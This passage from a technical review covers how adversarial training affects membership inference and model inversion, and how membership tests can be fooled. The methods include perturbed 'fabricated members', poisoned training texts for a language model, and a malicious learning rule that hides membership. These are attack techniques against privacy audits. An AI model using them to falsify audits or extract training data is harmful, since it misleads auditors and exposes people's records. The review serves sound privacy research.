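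Leakage also grew with the amount of adversarial training. When Song and colleagues applied it to none, half, three quarters and all of the CIFAR-10 training images, membership inference attacks on unaltered images were 57%, 67%, 71% and 75% accurate. Raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255 increased the accuracy from 64% to 69% and then 75%. Larger networks, which could fit the altered images more closely, leaked more. PixelDP, which adds noise inside the network, also increased leakage, even though it uses the mathematics of differential privacy.

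### When robustness does not cost privacy

Some of Song and colleagues' tests showed no conflict between robustness and privacy. On Fashion-MNIST, all three verifiable defences made the model less vulnerable to membership inference. The best attack was 52.7% accurate against the model trained with interval bound propagation, compared with 57.1% against the ordinary model and 64.5% against the one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. The interval bound propagation model was also more robust than the Mądry model, classifying 78% of test images correctly under adversarial attack compared with 68%. However, it classified only 86% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 92% for the ordinary model.

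Song and colleagues attribute the low leakage to underfitting. The verified bounds overestimate the real worst-case loss, so a network needs even more capacity to satisfy them at every training image. A network without that capacity behaves more similarly on members and non-members. To test this explanation, they trained a verifiable defence on only 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a fifth of the training set and few enough for the network to fit. Attack accuracy rose from 71.5% without the defence to 78.5% at a training budget of 0.75/255. At 1.5/255, the network fitted its training images less well and attack accuracy fell to 72.7%.

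Adversarial training can also be made to leak less without underfitting. Song and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the distribution of the network's raw scores similar for original and altered images. On Yale Face, robust test accuracy rose from 78% to 89%, and the model still classified 99% of its training images correctly. The membership inference attack's accuracy fell from 69% to 63%, still above the 56% it reached on the ordinary model. On Fashion-MNIST, the penalty lowered attack accuracy to 51%, below the ordinary model's, but training accuracy also dropped to 89%. Song and colleagues left open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

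Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, addressed this question in a model simple enough for exact answers. Each record has many independent features. Each feature averages μ in one class and −μ in the other, with a standard deviation of σ. A linear classifier with bounded weights learns from n records, and its overfitting is the difference between its average loss on fresh records and on training records. For a budget ε smaller than μ, Hayes proves that adversarial training overfits more than ordinary training whenever

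n > σ²/(2με) · ln((μ + ε)/(μ − ε))

If σ is ten times μ and ε is half of μ, this happens with more than about 110 records. With fewer than 100 records, adversarial training overfits less.

Training set size matters because of how this classifier sets its weights. Ordinary training changes the sign of a weight when the feature's sample average, measured in the direction of the true label, crosses zero. Adversarial training switches the weight at ε instead, because an attacker could cancel out a feature with a smaller average. In a large sample, the average is usually close to μ, which is closer to ε than to zero. A different sample is then more likely to change the adversarially trained weight than the ordinary one, so the adversarially trained weight reveals more about the sample.

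Hayes also proves that with ε = 2μ, adversarial training overfits less for every sample size. But a perturbation this large can move the average record of one class onto the average of the other, so the original label may no longer be right. Hayes acknowledges that "adversarial examples" is then a misnomer, so this result has little bearing on robustness in the usual sense.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255 matched the predicted effect of sample size. With 200 to 500 training images, adversarially trained networks leaked less than ordinary ones. Both leaked less as the training set grew, but leakage fell faster in the ordinary networks, and on the full training set the adversarially trained networks leaked more. Few developers would train an image classifier on only 500 images, and at realistic sizes Hayes's results mostly agree with those of Song and colleagues.

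A theoretical analysis also predicts that adversarial training weakens privacy. In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, He, Fu and colleagues (2020) compare the largest gradient that any record can produce in adversarial training with the largest in ordinary training. The ratio is usually above 1 and increases with the training budget. A larger gradient lets one record move the parameters further, and DP-SGD clips gradients to limit this influence. They treat the random variation between training batches as Laplace noise and derive a differential privacy guarantee that weakens as the ratio grows. A weaker guarantee does not prove that a model leaks more, but membership attacks in their experiments also tended to be more successful as the ratio grew.

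### Results with the likelihood-ratio attack

Both Hayes and Song and colleagues judged attacks by average accuracy and used one threshold for many records, which can hide serious leaks about a few people. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, added that attacks with a single threshold are worst at finding the members a model has memorized most. They define a record's memorization score as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus that probability when the record is left out of training. Highly memorized records tend to be difficult, so a single threshold often misses them.

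They therefore repeated the comparison with the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. For each method, they trained 128 networks, each on about 30,000 images. The methods included adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which also perturbs the network's parameters during training so that small parameter changes affect the loss less. The table gives results in percent and generalization gaps in percentage points. Robust accuracy is measured with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and "members found" is the share of members the attack identifies at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

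| Training | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Generalization gap, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-10 | Members found, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 34.2 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 38.8 | 17.0 | 23.8 | 68.6 |
| TRADES | 45.2 | 16.2 | 17.9 | 60.2 |
| Mądry and colleagues' method with AWP | 45.9 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES with AWP | 48.8 | 11.4 | 12.4 | 57.5 |

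The stronger attack confirms the main finding. Mądry and colleagues' training method nearly tripled the share of members the attack found on CIFAR-10, doubled it on CIFAR-100, and raised it from 5.3% to 10.6% on house-number images. Every adversarially trained model in these tests leaked more, on average, than its ordinary counterpart.

Among the adversarially trained models, however, the more robust ones did not leak more. Adding AWP to Mądry and colleagues' method made the CIFAR-10 model more robust and cut the share of members found by more than half, to 10.6%, compared with 8.2% for the ordinary model. That difference is smaller than the variation between the AWP models. The AWP models also fitted their training images less closely, with a training accuracy of 93% instead of 99%. On CIFAR-10, the five methods rank in the same order by generalization gap as by leakage. Within one method,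 increasing the budget did tend to raise leakage, at least up to 8/255, as Song and colleagues had found.

Li and colleagues also found that adversarial training generally raised memorization scores across 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. A raccoon image that ordinary models had hardly memorized became easier to identify as training data, while a camel image they had already memorized was about as exposed as before. Images with low memorization scores are usually typical, so adversarial training can expose typical records too. This weakens even the modest version of the out-of-distribution premise, that rare records leak the most.

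The absolute figures may overstate the danger in practice, because the likelihood-ratio attack is weaker against models trained with precautions against overfitting. Jebreel and Sánchez found that these precautions, or starting from a pretrained model, need not reduce accuracy. If these measures also work with adversarial training, they could narrow the difference in leakage between robust and ordinary models.

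A later survey, *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes leakage as increasing with robustness and calls this a broader trade-off across empirical and certified defences. That is more general than these results allow. It fits the effect of larger training budgets and most comparisons with ordinary models, but not the results with AWP or the verifiable defences on Fashion-MNIST.

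### A trade-off in model inversion

Two studies from 2026 found a related trade-off for model inversion, a different privacy attack, which in these studies meant reconstructing a person's face from a model trained on photographs of that person. Neither study tested membership inference.

In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer attacked face-recognition models. The attacker has the model's parameters and an image generator, and searches for a generated face that the model assigns to the target person. A separate classifier then checks whether this face matches that person.

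In one of their experiments, model inversion failed on a network that would be almost perfectly vulnerable to membership inference. They shuffled the training labels, so the network could fit them only by memorizing them, and it reached 99.6% accuracy on the training set and 0.1% on the test set. An attacker could therefore call a record a member whenever the network predicted its assigned label, even though the network didn't reveal what a class looks like. Another experiment showed that a model can reveal what a class looks like without having seen most of each picture. They deleted more than 97% of the pixels in each training image, and 59% of the reconstructions from the resulting model were still recognizable, compared with 63% from a model of similar accuracy trained on whole images.

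They also tested three defences designed to reduce the information a model keeps about its training data. All three lowered both reconstruction and robustness. On one set of faces, 88% of reconstructions from an undefended network succeeded, and the network labelled 90% of images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the strongest defence, reconstruction fell to 19% and accuracy under the same pixel changes fell to zero. Across 18 models, a regression on ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attacks of three sizes explained about 95% of the variation in reconstruction.

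Two details make this less striking. The regression fitted five coefficients to only 18 models, which makes a close fit easier to get than with more data. All the models also had zero robust accuracy at 8/255, so the comparison relies on much smaller budgets. A change of 0.0005 is about an eighth of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. At that scale, the figures are more useful as a measure of which features a model relies on than as evidence of practical robustness.

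A controlled experiment gives better evidence of cause. Torp and colleagues slightly altered an image of one person until the network classified it as another, then trained the network to give the second person's label. This is roughly the reverse of adversarial training, and it pushes the network towards the useful but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. They trained ten networks, randomly choosing half to train this way. The method reduced successful reconstruction from 84% to 6.5%, but made the networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples.

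Four other defences, which interfere with the gradients that the inversion attack follows, did not fit the pattern at first. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, suspected that the attack was failing for technical reasons, so they changed its loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. For one of these defences, reconstruction rose from 10.5% to 69.2%. They also replaced the classifier that judges the faces with an adversarially trained one. With both changes, a regression fitted to undefended models and the original three defences explained about 74% of the variation among other models, including adversarially trained ones, compared with 60% before.

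The choice of judge strongly affects the result. For the same set of reconstructions from one adversarially trained model, the standard judge recognized 43% and the adversarially trained judge 90%. For an undefended model, the standard judge recognized 82% and the adversarially trained judge 46%. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the correct one. An adversarially trained judge may recognize faces from an adversarially trained model more easily because both rely on the same kinds of feature, so part of the higher recognition rate could come from the measurement.

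### Can a shared mechanism produce a trade-off?

A defender of the common-cause argument could reply that a trade-off is evidence of a connection. If changing one property of a model makes one attack harder and the other easier, both attacks depend on that property. Failing the repair test would then rule out only causes that affect both attacks in the same direction.

Adversarial training may make model inversion easier. Smith and colleagues suggest that a robust model's gradients follow visible features, such as eyes and mouths, which the attack's image generator can reproduce. Fragile patterns make a model easier to fool but do not help an attacker reconstruct a recognizable face. Direct support for this explanation is still limited, because a measure of how well the gradients matched the generator's faces explained under 9% of the variation in reconstruction among models outside the fitted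 set. Even if the explanation is right, it does not support the premise that both kinds of attack exploit out-of-distribution inputs. Typical adversarial examples exploit a model's response to changes that lead off the surface of natural images, whereas the inversion attack searches among natural-looking faces.

For membership inference, the reply is right that the two attacks are connected. Adversarial training can make a model less sensitive to changes in its training records but more dependent on which records it was trained on. Song and colleagues' attacks exploit the resulting difference between members and non-members. But a membership attacker benefits when the model is robust around members, whereas an attacker using adversarial examples benefits when it is not robust around the inputs under attack.

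Gains in robustness also do not always increase leakage, as they should if robustness itself exposed members. Adding AWP or the penalty on raw scores improved robustness and reduced leakage together. Both methods narrow the difference between the model's behaviour on training images and on new ones. That difference directly helps a membership attacker, but an attacker who wants a wrong label can succeed without it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 model misclassified every altered image, whether or not the original was in its training set.

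## Perturbing an input to change its membership verdict

As *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes, a membership test usually computes a score from the model's output for a record and labels the record a member if the score exceeds a threshold. The test therefore has its own decision boundary, and adversarial examples may exist for it. The boundary attacks described earlier used the size of a perturbation to infer membership, but a perturbation can also make the inference wrong.

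### Noise on the reported confidences

Defenders were the first to exploit this. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) protects a model by altering the confidences it reports, so that an attack model using them to infer membership gives a useless answer. The defender does not know which attack model the attacker uses, so they train a substitute and rely on transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one classifier to fool others.

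MemGuard aims for a membership probability of exactly 0.5, because if it always reversed the verdict, an attacker who knew about the defence could reverse it back. MemGuard works in two phases.

1. Find the smallest change to the confidences for which the substitute outputs 0.5. The confidences must still add up to one, and the predicted label must stay the same.
2. Apply this change with a probability that keeps the average distortion within a budget.

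Suppose the model reports confidences of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, and changing them to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 makes the substitute output 0.5. The absolute changes add up to 0.54. With a budget of 0.27, MemGuard would apply the change half the time. It makes this random choice once per record and returns the same answer each time that record is submitted, so an attacker cannot recover the true confidences by repeating the query.

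On a dataset of location check-ins, the best attack that Jia and colleagues tried was 81% accurate without the defence. With an average distortion of about 0.8, out of a maximum of 2, none of the attacks did better than guessing.

Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found MemGuard's protection much weaker than first reported when they repeated the test with simple thresholds set separately for each class. Against the defended models, they reached 69.1% accuracy on the location data and 74.2% on Texas hospital stays, where Jia and colleagues' attacks had reached 50.1% and 50.3%. MemGuard still lowered the best attack's accuracy by 12 and 5 percentage points, respectively. Song and Mittal point out that most of the original attacks took no account of the defence, and they recommend that attackers train their shadow models with it switched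 on.

Nearly all the remaining leakage came from the model's mistakes. The gap attack, which uses only those mistakes, was 68.7% accurate on the location data and 74.2% on the hospital stays, with or without MemGuard. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call such defences "confidence masking", by analogy with gradient masking. They suggest checking whether an attack that uses confidences does much worse than the gap attack. If it does, the defence is hiding the leak rather than removing it. Researchers still use MemGuard for comparison. For example, *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) includes it among six defence conditions tested with four attacks, including the likelihood-ratio attack.

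### Making a non-member look like a member

Gao and colleagues alter the input instead of the output, and they do so to fool an auditor. An auditor can use a membership test as evidence that a developer trained on someone's pictures without permission. A dishonest claimant could slightly alter pictures that the developer never used, submit them to the auditor, and obtain a false finding of membership. Gao and colleagues call these altered pictures "fabricated members".

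The fabricator looks for the change that most increases the model's confidence in the true label:

maximize p_y(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An ordinary adversarial attacker lowers this confidence until the label is wrong. In the two-input model, that attacker moved the record (1, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.9) with a budget of 0.4. A fabricator with the same budget would move it the opposite way, to (1.4, 0.1). This raises the score from 1.5 to 2.7 and the confidence from 0.82 to 0.94, and the label stays correct.

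The search uses projected gradient descent with the sign reversed, so it lowers the loss. Gao and colleagues also average each gradient with earlier ones and shrink the steps smoothly over 100 iterations. These changes improve only slightly on plain reversal, by at most about two percentage points in their comparison at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The fabricator needs the model's parameters, although Gao and colleagues note that existing black-box methods could replace the gradients.

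They expect one altered image to fool many tests, because most tests, including the loss threshold and the likelihood-ratio attack, rely on the confidence in the true label. They checked this with four tests. Attack R compares the target with models trained without the record, and RMIA compares the record's likelihood ratio with those of other records. The table shows how often each test gives a random non-member a higher score than a random member (guessing would give 50%), first for unaltered non-members and then for non-members altered by up to 4/255.

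| Images | Loss threshold | Attack R | Likelihood ratio | RMIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37% → 95% | 31% → 89% | 28% → 35% | 28% → 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% → 61% | 10% → 52% | 4% → 34% | 8% → 32% |
| House numbers | 44% → 96% | 43% → 94% | 39% → 59% | 39% → 57% |
| CINIC-10 (CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures) | 27% → 93% | 22% → 84% | 15% → 50% | 17% → 39% |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 1/255 makes the loss threshold worse than guessing, with 60% of pairs in the wrong order. On larger photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the same change puts 94% in the wrong order.

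Gao and colleagues describe the transfer between tests as strong, but the table supports this only for Attack R. On CIFAR-10, fabrication hardly weakens the likelihood-ratio attack or RMIA. They do not explain the difference, but shadow models may also become more confident on the altered image, which would make the target model's confidence stand out less.

A confidence can also be too high to be typical of a member. Suppose a record's scores average 1.5 in models trained on it, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 0.5 in other models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. (Niu and colleagues found that training on a record tends to make its score less variable.) A score of 2 then favours membership by 37 to one, but a score of 3.5 counts against it by about 40 to one, because it is so far above what members normally get. A fabricator who maximizes confidence could overshoot like this. Attack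 R uses no models trained on the record, so overshooting would not count against membership there.

### The collapse of the gradient

Fabrication leaves a trace in the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. As the search raises the confidence, the gradient's norm (its length) shrinks. Gao and colleagues call this gradient-norm collapse. In the two-input model, the norm falls from 0.41 at the original record to 0.14 at the fabricated one.

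Some of this is due only to the higher confidence. Gao and colleagues therefore compared true and fabricated members with similar confidence. Between 0.90 and 0.95, the average norm was 1.09 for true members and 0.73 for fabricated ones. Between 0.98 and 0.99, the averages were 0.82 and 0.49, respectively. The fabricated members might have clustered near the top of each confidence range, but this could explain little of the difference. Moving up a whole range lowered the true members' norm by at most 15%, while the fabricated members' norm was at least 33% below that of true members in the same range.

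They also prove a theorem about a single step of the search. Let g be the gradient at x, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input moves. The proof assumes that the budget is small enough for a second-order approximation of the loss to be accurate. After a step of size α, from x to x − α · sign(g), the squared norm of the gradient is then approximately

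‖g‖² − 2α · gᵀH sign(g) + α² · ‖H sign(g)‖²

This is smaller than ‖g‖² whenever

0 < α < 2gᵀH sign(g) / ‖H sign(g)‖²

Such a step size exists only if gᵀH sign(g) is positive, which the theorem doesn't state as an assumption. Roughly, the loss has to flatten out as the input moves downhill. The two-input model meets this condition everywhere, but a deep network may not. For example, if an image starts near a local peak of the loss, the slope gets steeper at first. The theorem also covers only one small step, whereas the attack takes up to 100, so the evidence that the norm usually collapses over the whole search comes from the measurements.

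### Detecting fabricated members

Detectors that look for unusual features are of little use against fabricated members. Gao and colleagues measured the Mahalanobis distance and local intrinsic dimensionality (an estimate of how many dimensions the data around an image occupy) of true and fabricated members. Both measures had nearly the same distribution in the two groups. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which has to acquire features of a wrong class, a fabricated member only has to become a more convincing example of its own class.

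The gradient norm separates the groups much better. Gao and colleagues' detector takes the images that the loss threshold classifies as members and flags those with a small gradient norm. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, its AUC was 0.91. An auditor without the model's parameters can estimate the gradient from the model's confidences by shifting the image both ways along 100 random directions. This takes 200 queries per image and lowered the AUC to about 0.82 in the paper's supplement.

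An auditor can also build the gradient into the membership test. Ordinary non-members tend to have larger gradient norms than members, and fabricated members have smaller ones, so the norm alone cannot pick out true members. Gao and colleagues multiply the existing score by a weight:

w = tanh(λ · ‖∇L(x, y)‖)

The weight is close to 0 when the norm is very small, which lowers the scores of fabricated members. It never exceeds 1, so a non-member with a huge gradient does not get a huge score. The table shows the effect on the likelihood-ratio attack with λ = 5. Half of the tested images were members, a quarter were fabricated members and a quarter were ordinary non-members.

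| Images | AUC, original test | AUC, weighted test | Members found at 1% false positives, original | Members found at 1% false positives, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 9.9% | 11.6% |
| House numbers | 0.51 | 0.73 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The weighting improves the AUC in every case but still finds few members at the low false positive rates that matter in an accusation of copyright infringement. For RMIA on CIFAR-100, it lowered the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate from 26.4% to at most 25.9%.

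A fabricator who knows about the detector can try to keep the gradient large. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding the gradient norm to the fabricator's objective. (The printed formula subtracts the norm, which would shrink it further, but they report that it grew, so the sign is probably a misprint.) At the strongest setting, the detector's AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.59. But the altered images then barely affected the likelihood-ratio attack, which misordered 28.8% of pairs, compared with 28.1% for unaltered images and 35.2% when the fabricator ignored the detector.

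They conclude that the fabricator faces an unavoidable trade-off, but their evidence is limited. They ran this experiment only against the likelihood-ratio attack on CIFAR-10, where fabrication had achieved little to begin with. Against the loss threshold, a fabricator could give up much of the attack's strength and still succeed. Better-informed attackers have also defeated many adversarial-example detectors, which is another reason for caution.

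Training the model with privacy protection doesn't seem to help the auditor. With DP-SGD or either of two other defences, the likelihood-ratio attack put 40% to 45% of pairs in the wrong order after fabrication. Gao and colleagues interpret this as fabrication becoming more effective. But these defences weaken membership tests even without fabrication, so we can't tell how much of the increase is due to fabrication without the same figures for unaltered images.

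The simplest protection is for the auditor to obtain the original picture from an independent source, since the attack works only if the fabricator can alter the image before the test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that the method does not carry over easily to text or tables, where it is harder to define an imperceptible change.

### Poisoning the training data

In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) found another way to falsify the verdict for text. Their attacker changes S in F(S, x) by planting other texts in the training data, for instance by editing web pages that a developer will later collect. The queried text x stays the same, whereas Gao and colleagues' fabricator changes it.

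Membership is harder to define for text, because a model may have trained on a paraphrase or a long quotation. Some researchers therefore count a text as a member if the training data contain a close neighbour, such as a text that shares a sequence of seven tokens with it. Mangaokar and colleagues exploit the mismatch between such definitions and what raises a test's score. To make a non-member look like a member, they add training texts that do not count as its neighbours but produce similar activations in the model. To hide a member, they replace its neighbour with a text that barely meets the definition and gives the model little information about the member.

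They fine-tuned a language model with 6.9 billion parameters on 100,000 background texts and 500 target texts containing personal information, and held back another 500 targets as non-members. They used one poisoned text for each member and ten for each non-member. With the seven-token definition, the AUC of a loss test fell from 0.59 to 0.25. The AUC of the best test, which compares the loss with that of a second model, fell from 0.65 to 0.09, so it was wrong far more often than right. A test that combined evidence from many texts to decide whether the whole set was in the training data also failed, giving wrong answers with high confidence for both members and non-members.

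The best test suffered most, which agrees with a theorem in the same paper. Averaged over thresholds, a test's advantage on clean data plus its advantage on poisoned data cannot exceed an error term that measures how imperfectly the poisoned texts imitate the texts they replace. With perfect imitation, a test with an average advantage of 0.3 on clean data would have an average advantage of −0.3 or lower on poisoned data. The theorem assumes a powerful attacker who can replace all of a member's neighbours.

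How wrong the falsified verdicts are depends on the definition of membership. If only an exact copy counts, the attacker can plant near-copies of a text and the test will classify the text as a member. Planting copies with the case of some letters changed lowered the loss test's AUC from 0.55 to 0.08. The verdict is false by this definition, but the model has learned most of what the text contains. The results with broader definitions are more damaging to the tests, although the experiments covered only fine-tuning, and the tests were weak even before the poisoning.

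### An attack on a test is not a shared cause

Gao and colleagues showed that membership scores are sensitive to the input. An attacker can use gradients against almost any threshold on a network's output, so the fact that the same gradient methods now defeat both a classifier and a membership test does not establish that the two attacks have a common cause. Carlini and Wagner defeated outlier detectors in much the same way, and nobody concludes from this that outlier detection and adversarial examples have the same cause.

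The steep classifier invented earlier gives every natural record a score of 10 for its true label and has learned nothing from any training record. If an auditor set a membership threshold of 15, no natural record would pass, but changing the number a by 0.006 would raise the score to 16 and produce a "member" verdict. The verdict can be fabricated even though there is no membership information to infer. Another of the invented classifiers has a confidence of 0.99 for every query if one particular patient was in the training set, and 0.90 otherwise, so it reveals that patient's membership completely. No change to the queried record could falsify this verdict, because the confidence does not depend on the input.

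The argument about mismatched distributions does apply to fabricated queries. An auditor calibrates the threshold on unaltered non-members, but a fabricator submits images from a different distribution. This mismatch explains why the auditor's test fails on those images, but not why it works on honest queries, where the non-members come from the distribution the auditor expected.

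## Whether overfitting and memorization explain both attacks

The main alternative to the out-of-distribution explanation is that both attacks exploit models that fit their training records too closely, which doesn't require unusual inputs. On this view, such a model behaves differently on its training records than on other data, and its decision boundary takes shapes that an attacker can exploit. This excessive fit is called overfitting when it is measured on average across records, and memorization when it is measured for a single record.

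### From the generalization gap to a membership attack

Yeom and colleagues proved part of this account by showing that overfitting is sufficient for membership inference. Their attack on losses between 0 and B, described earlier, answers "non-member" for a share of each group, members and fresh records, equal to that group's average loss divided by B. Its advantage is the difference between the two shares, which is the generalization gap divided by B. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this becomes the gap attack, whose advantage is the gap in accuracy. The proof assumes nothing about the type of model or how typical the records are.

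A second theorem covers models that predict a quantity, such as a drug dose, with normally distributed errors. The attacker's advantage depends only on the ratio of the spread of errors on fresh records to the spread on training records. If the spread is twice as wide on fresh records, the advantage is 0.32. *Overfitting, robustness, and malicious algorithms*, the journal version of the work, reports tests on regression models and decision trees. The results matched the theory when the attacker knew both spreads. Attackers who knew only the training error did better than predicted, because training errors clustered more tightly at zero than they would in a normal distribution.

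The best attack's advantage is at least as large as the accuracy gap and can be much larger. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model, Song and colleagues' confidence-threshold attack achieved an advantage about three times the gap.

### A stable learning rule that leaks

Membership inference does not require overfitting, however. Yeom and colleagues call a learning rule stable if replacing one training record barely changes the average loss on that record, which is equivalent to a small average generalization gap. They show how to modify a stable rule so that it remains almost as stable but reveals which records it was trained on to an attacker who shares secret keys with it.

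1. For each training record and each key, the rule computes a pseudorandom input and a pseudorandom label.
2. The finished model returns that label at that input. Everywhere else, it behaves like the original model.
3. To test a candidate record, the attacker computes the same inputs and labels from the keys and queries the model. If every label matches, the record is a member.

A non-member passes only by chance, with a probability of one in a thousand for ten labels and three keys. Natural records almost never match the pseudorandom inputs, so the generalization gap hardly changes.

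The proof allows the model to be an arbitrary function, but ordinary networks can do the same. The journal version describes convolutional networks trained on the usual images plus three pseudorandom records per image. Once the networks were large enough, the attack's advantage was at least 0.98 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and accuracy fell by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. The attack worked equally well on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although the generalization gap was below 2 points on MNIST and about 80 on CIFAR-100.

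This attack depends on out-of-distribution queries only because a malicious trainer hid the information in pseudorandom inputs, which look like noise. It also depends on memorization, because a network can't reproduce random labels any other way. The example therefore shows that leakage can occur without overfitting to natural records, but not that it can occur without memorization.

### Why accurate models memorize rare records

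Feldman (2019) argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that accurate models often have to memorize some training examples. Many datasets contain a few common kinds of example and a long tail of rare ones, such as unusual combinations of symptoms. In a training set of n records, some kinds appear exactly once. The learner cannot tell whether such a record is a fluke that will never recur or an example of a kind that will make up about one in n future inputs. If the tail is long enough, these rare kinds together make up enough of the future inputs that the learner does best by fitting all such records, including the flukes.

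Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training records are each the only example of their kind, and that each of these kinds makes up one in 20,000 future inputs on average, or 10% of future inputs in total. A learner that did not fit the 2,000 records could lose up to ten percentage points of accuracy. This argument assumes that the right label for a rare kind cannot be inferred from the other kinds. It is weak when a few common kinds make up nearly the whole distribution.

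Feldman's memorization score, which Li and colleagues used in their study of adversarial training, equals the gap attack's membership advantage on a record. The score is the probability that a model labels the record correctly when trained with it, minus the probability when trained without it. These two probabilities are the gap attack's true and false positive rates for that record.

Averaged over training sets, the memorization score also almost exactly equals the generalization gap. The first probability averages to the accuracy on training records, and the second to the accuracy on fresh records of a model trained on one record fewer. So overfitting is the average of memorization across records, as long as all records come from one distribution and only the correctness of the label counts. The gap can still be small when a model has heavily memorized a few people's records.

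Feldman's argument explains why rare members leak most, and it doesn't rely on inputs outside the distribution. Rare patients are part of the distribution, and the model memorizes them because doing so may help with similar patients later. The argument also suggests that accuracy requires some leakage. But it gives no reason to expect adversarial examples, since memorizing a correctly labelled rare record should help with similar inputs.

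### How memorized noise creates adversarial examples

Memorizing a wrongly labelled record, by contrast, can make a model vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *How Benign Is Benign Overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) consider a model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones. If a mislabelled record is within the attacker's allowed perturbation of a new input, the attacker can change the input to match that record and get the wrong label. They prove that if the data lie in small, dense clusters, even a low rate of label noise can make most inputs vulnerable.

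Suppose a cluster contains one in 1,000 inputs and is small enough for an attacker to move any point in it to any other. A training set of 50,000 records would then have about 50 in the cluster. The chance that at least one of the 50 is mislabelled is about 39% if 1% of labels are wrong, and over 99% if 10% are wrong. With many such clusters, 1% label noise would expose about 39% of inputs, but ordinary accuracy might hardly fall because each error could be confined to a tiny region.

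The assumption about clusters is the weak point, because natural photographs are usually much farther apart than the usual perturbation budgets, so few test images have a mislabelled training image within that distance. Sanyal and colleagues also found in experiments that networks became more vulnerable when they fitted added label noise. They concluded that noise is one of several causes, because removing it did not make networks robust.

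Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, connect the fitting of noise to input sensitivity without assuming clusters. They measure sensitivity by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the model's output to the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n records in d dimensions, and that σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known. If the model's average squared error on the training records is below σ² by some fixed margin, it must have fitted part of the noise. With high probability, its Lipschitz constant is then at least of the order of

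√(nd/p)

The factor in front depends on the margin and on σ, and the result ignores logarithmic terms.

The law rests on three main assumptions.

- The labels contain noise, so σ² is above zero.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that a function without steep slopes takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs, as it does on a high-dimensional sphere.
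- The parameters are bounded, and small changes to them change the output only slightly.

In the proof, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant K matches the noise in n labels with probability only about e^(−nd/K²), because isoperimetry keeps its values nearly constant. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about nd/K², so K must be at least about √(nd/p).

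For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, nd is about 154 million. The square root of nd divided by the number of parameters is about 12 for a network with one million parameters and 4 for one with ten million. These figures only show how the bound scales, because the constants are unknown and the effective dimension of photographs is probably lower than 3,072.

The law sets a minimum for the model's steepest slope but not its location, so it does not imply an adversarial example near any particular image. Having enough parameters also does not guarantee a smooth model. But the law does suggest that dataset size and model size affect the two attacks differently. Adding records raises the minimum slope but generally weakens membership inference. More parameters lower the minimum, but in Song and colleagues' tests of adversarial training, larger networks leaked more membership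 information.

### Curvature of the loss as a bridge

Input-loss curvature is the closest thing to a quantitative link between the two attacks. It measures how quickly the gradient of the loss changes as the input changes, and is usually defined as the trace of the Hessian, the sum of the second derivatives of the loss with respect to each input value. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) proposed it as a measure of memorization in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*. They averaged each training image's curvature over training and found that images with high curvature tended to be rare, mislabelled or ambiguous. The scores were similar to memorization scores that Feldman and Zhang had computed by training thousands of models, but took about a thousandth of the computation.

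Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*, looked for a theoretical reason. Their proof compares a record with a close neighbour in the training set. If a model trained without the record has low loss on the neighbour and the loss surface is flat between them, it will also have low loss on the record. Training on the record then makes little difference, so its memorization score is low. The theorem states that, with high probability,

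memorization score ≤ curvature / L + c

where L is the largest possible loss and the curvature is that of models trained without the record.

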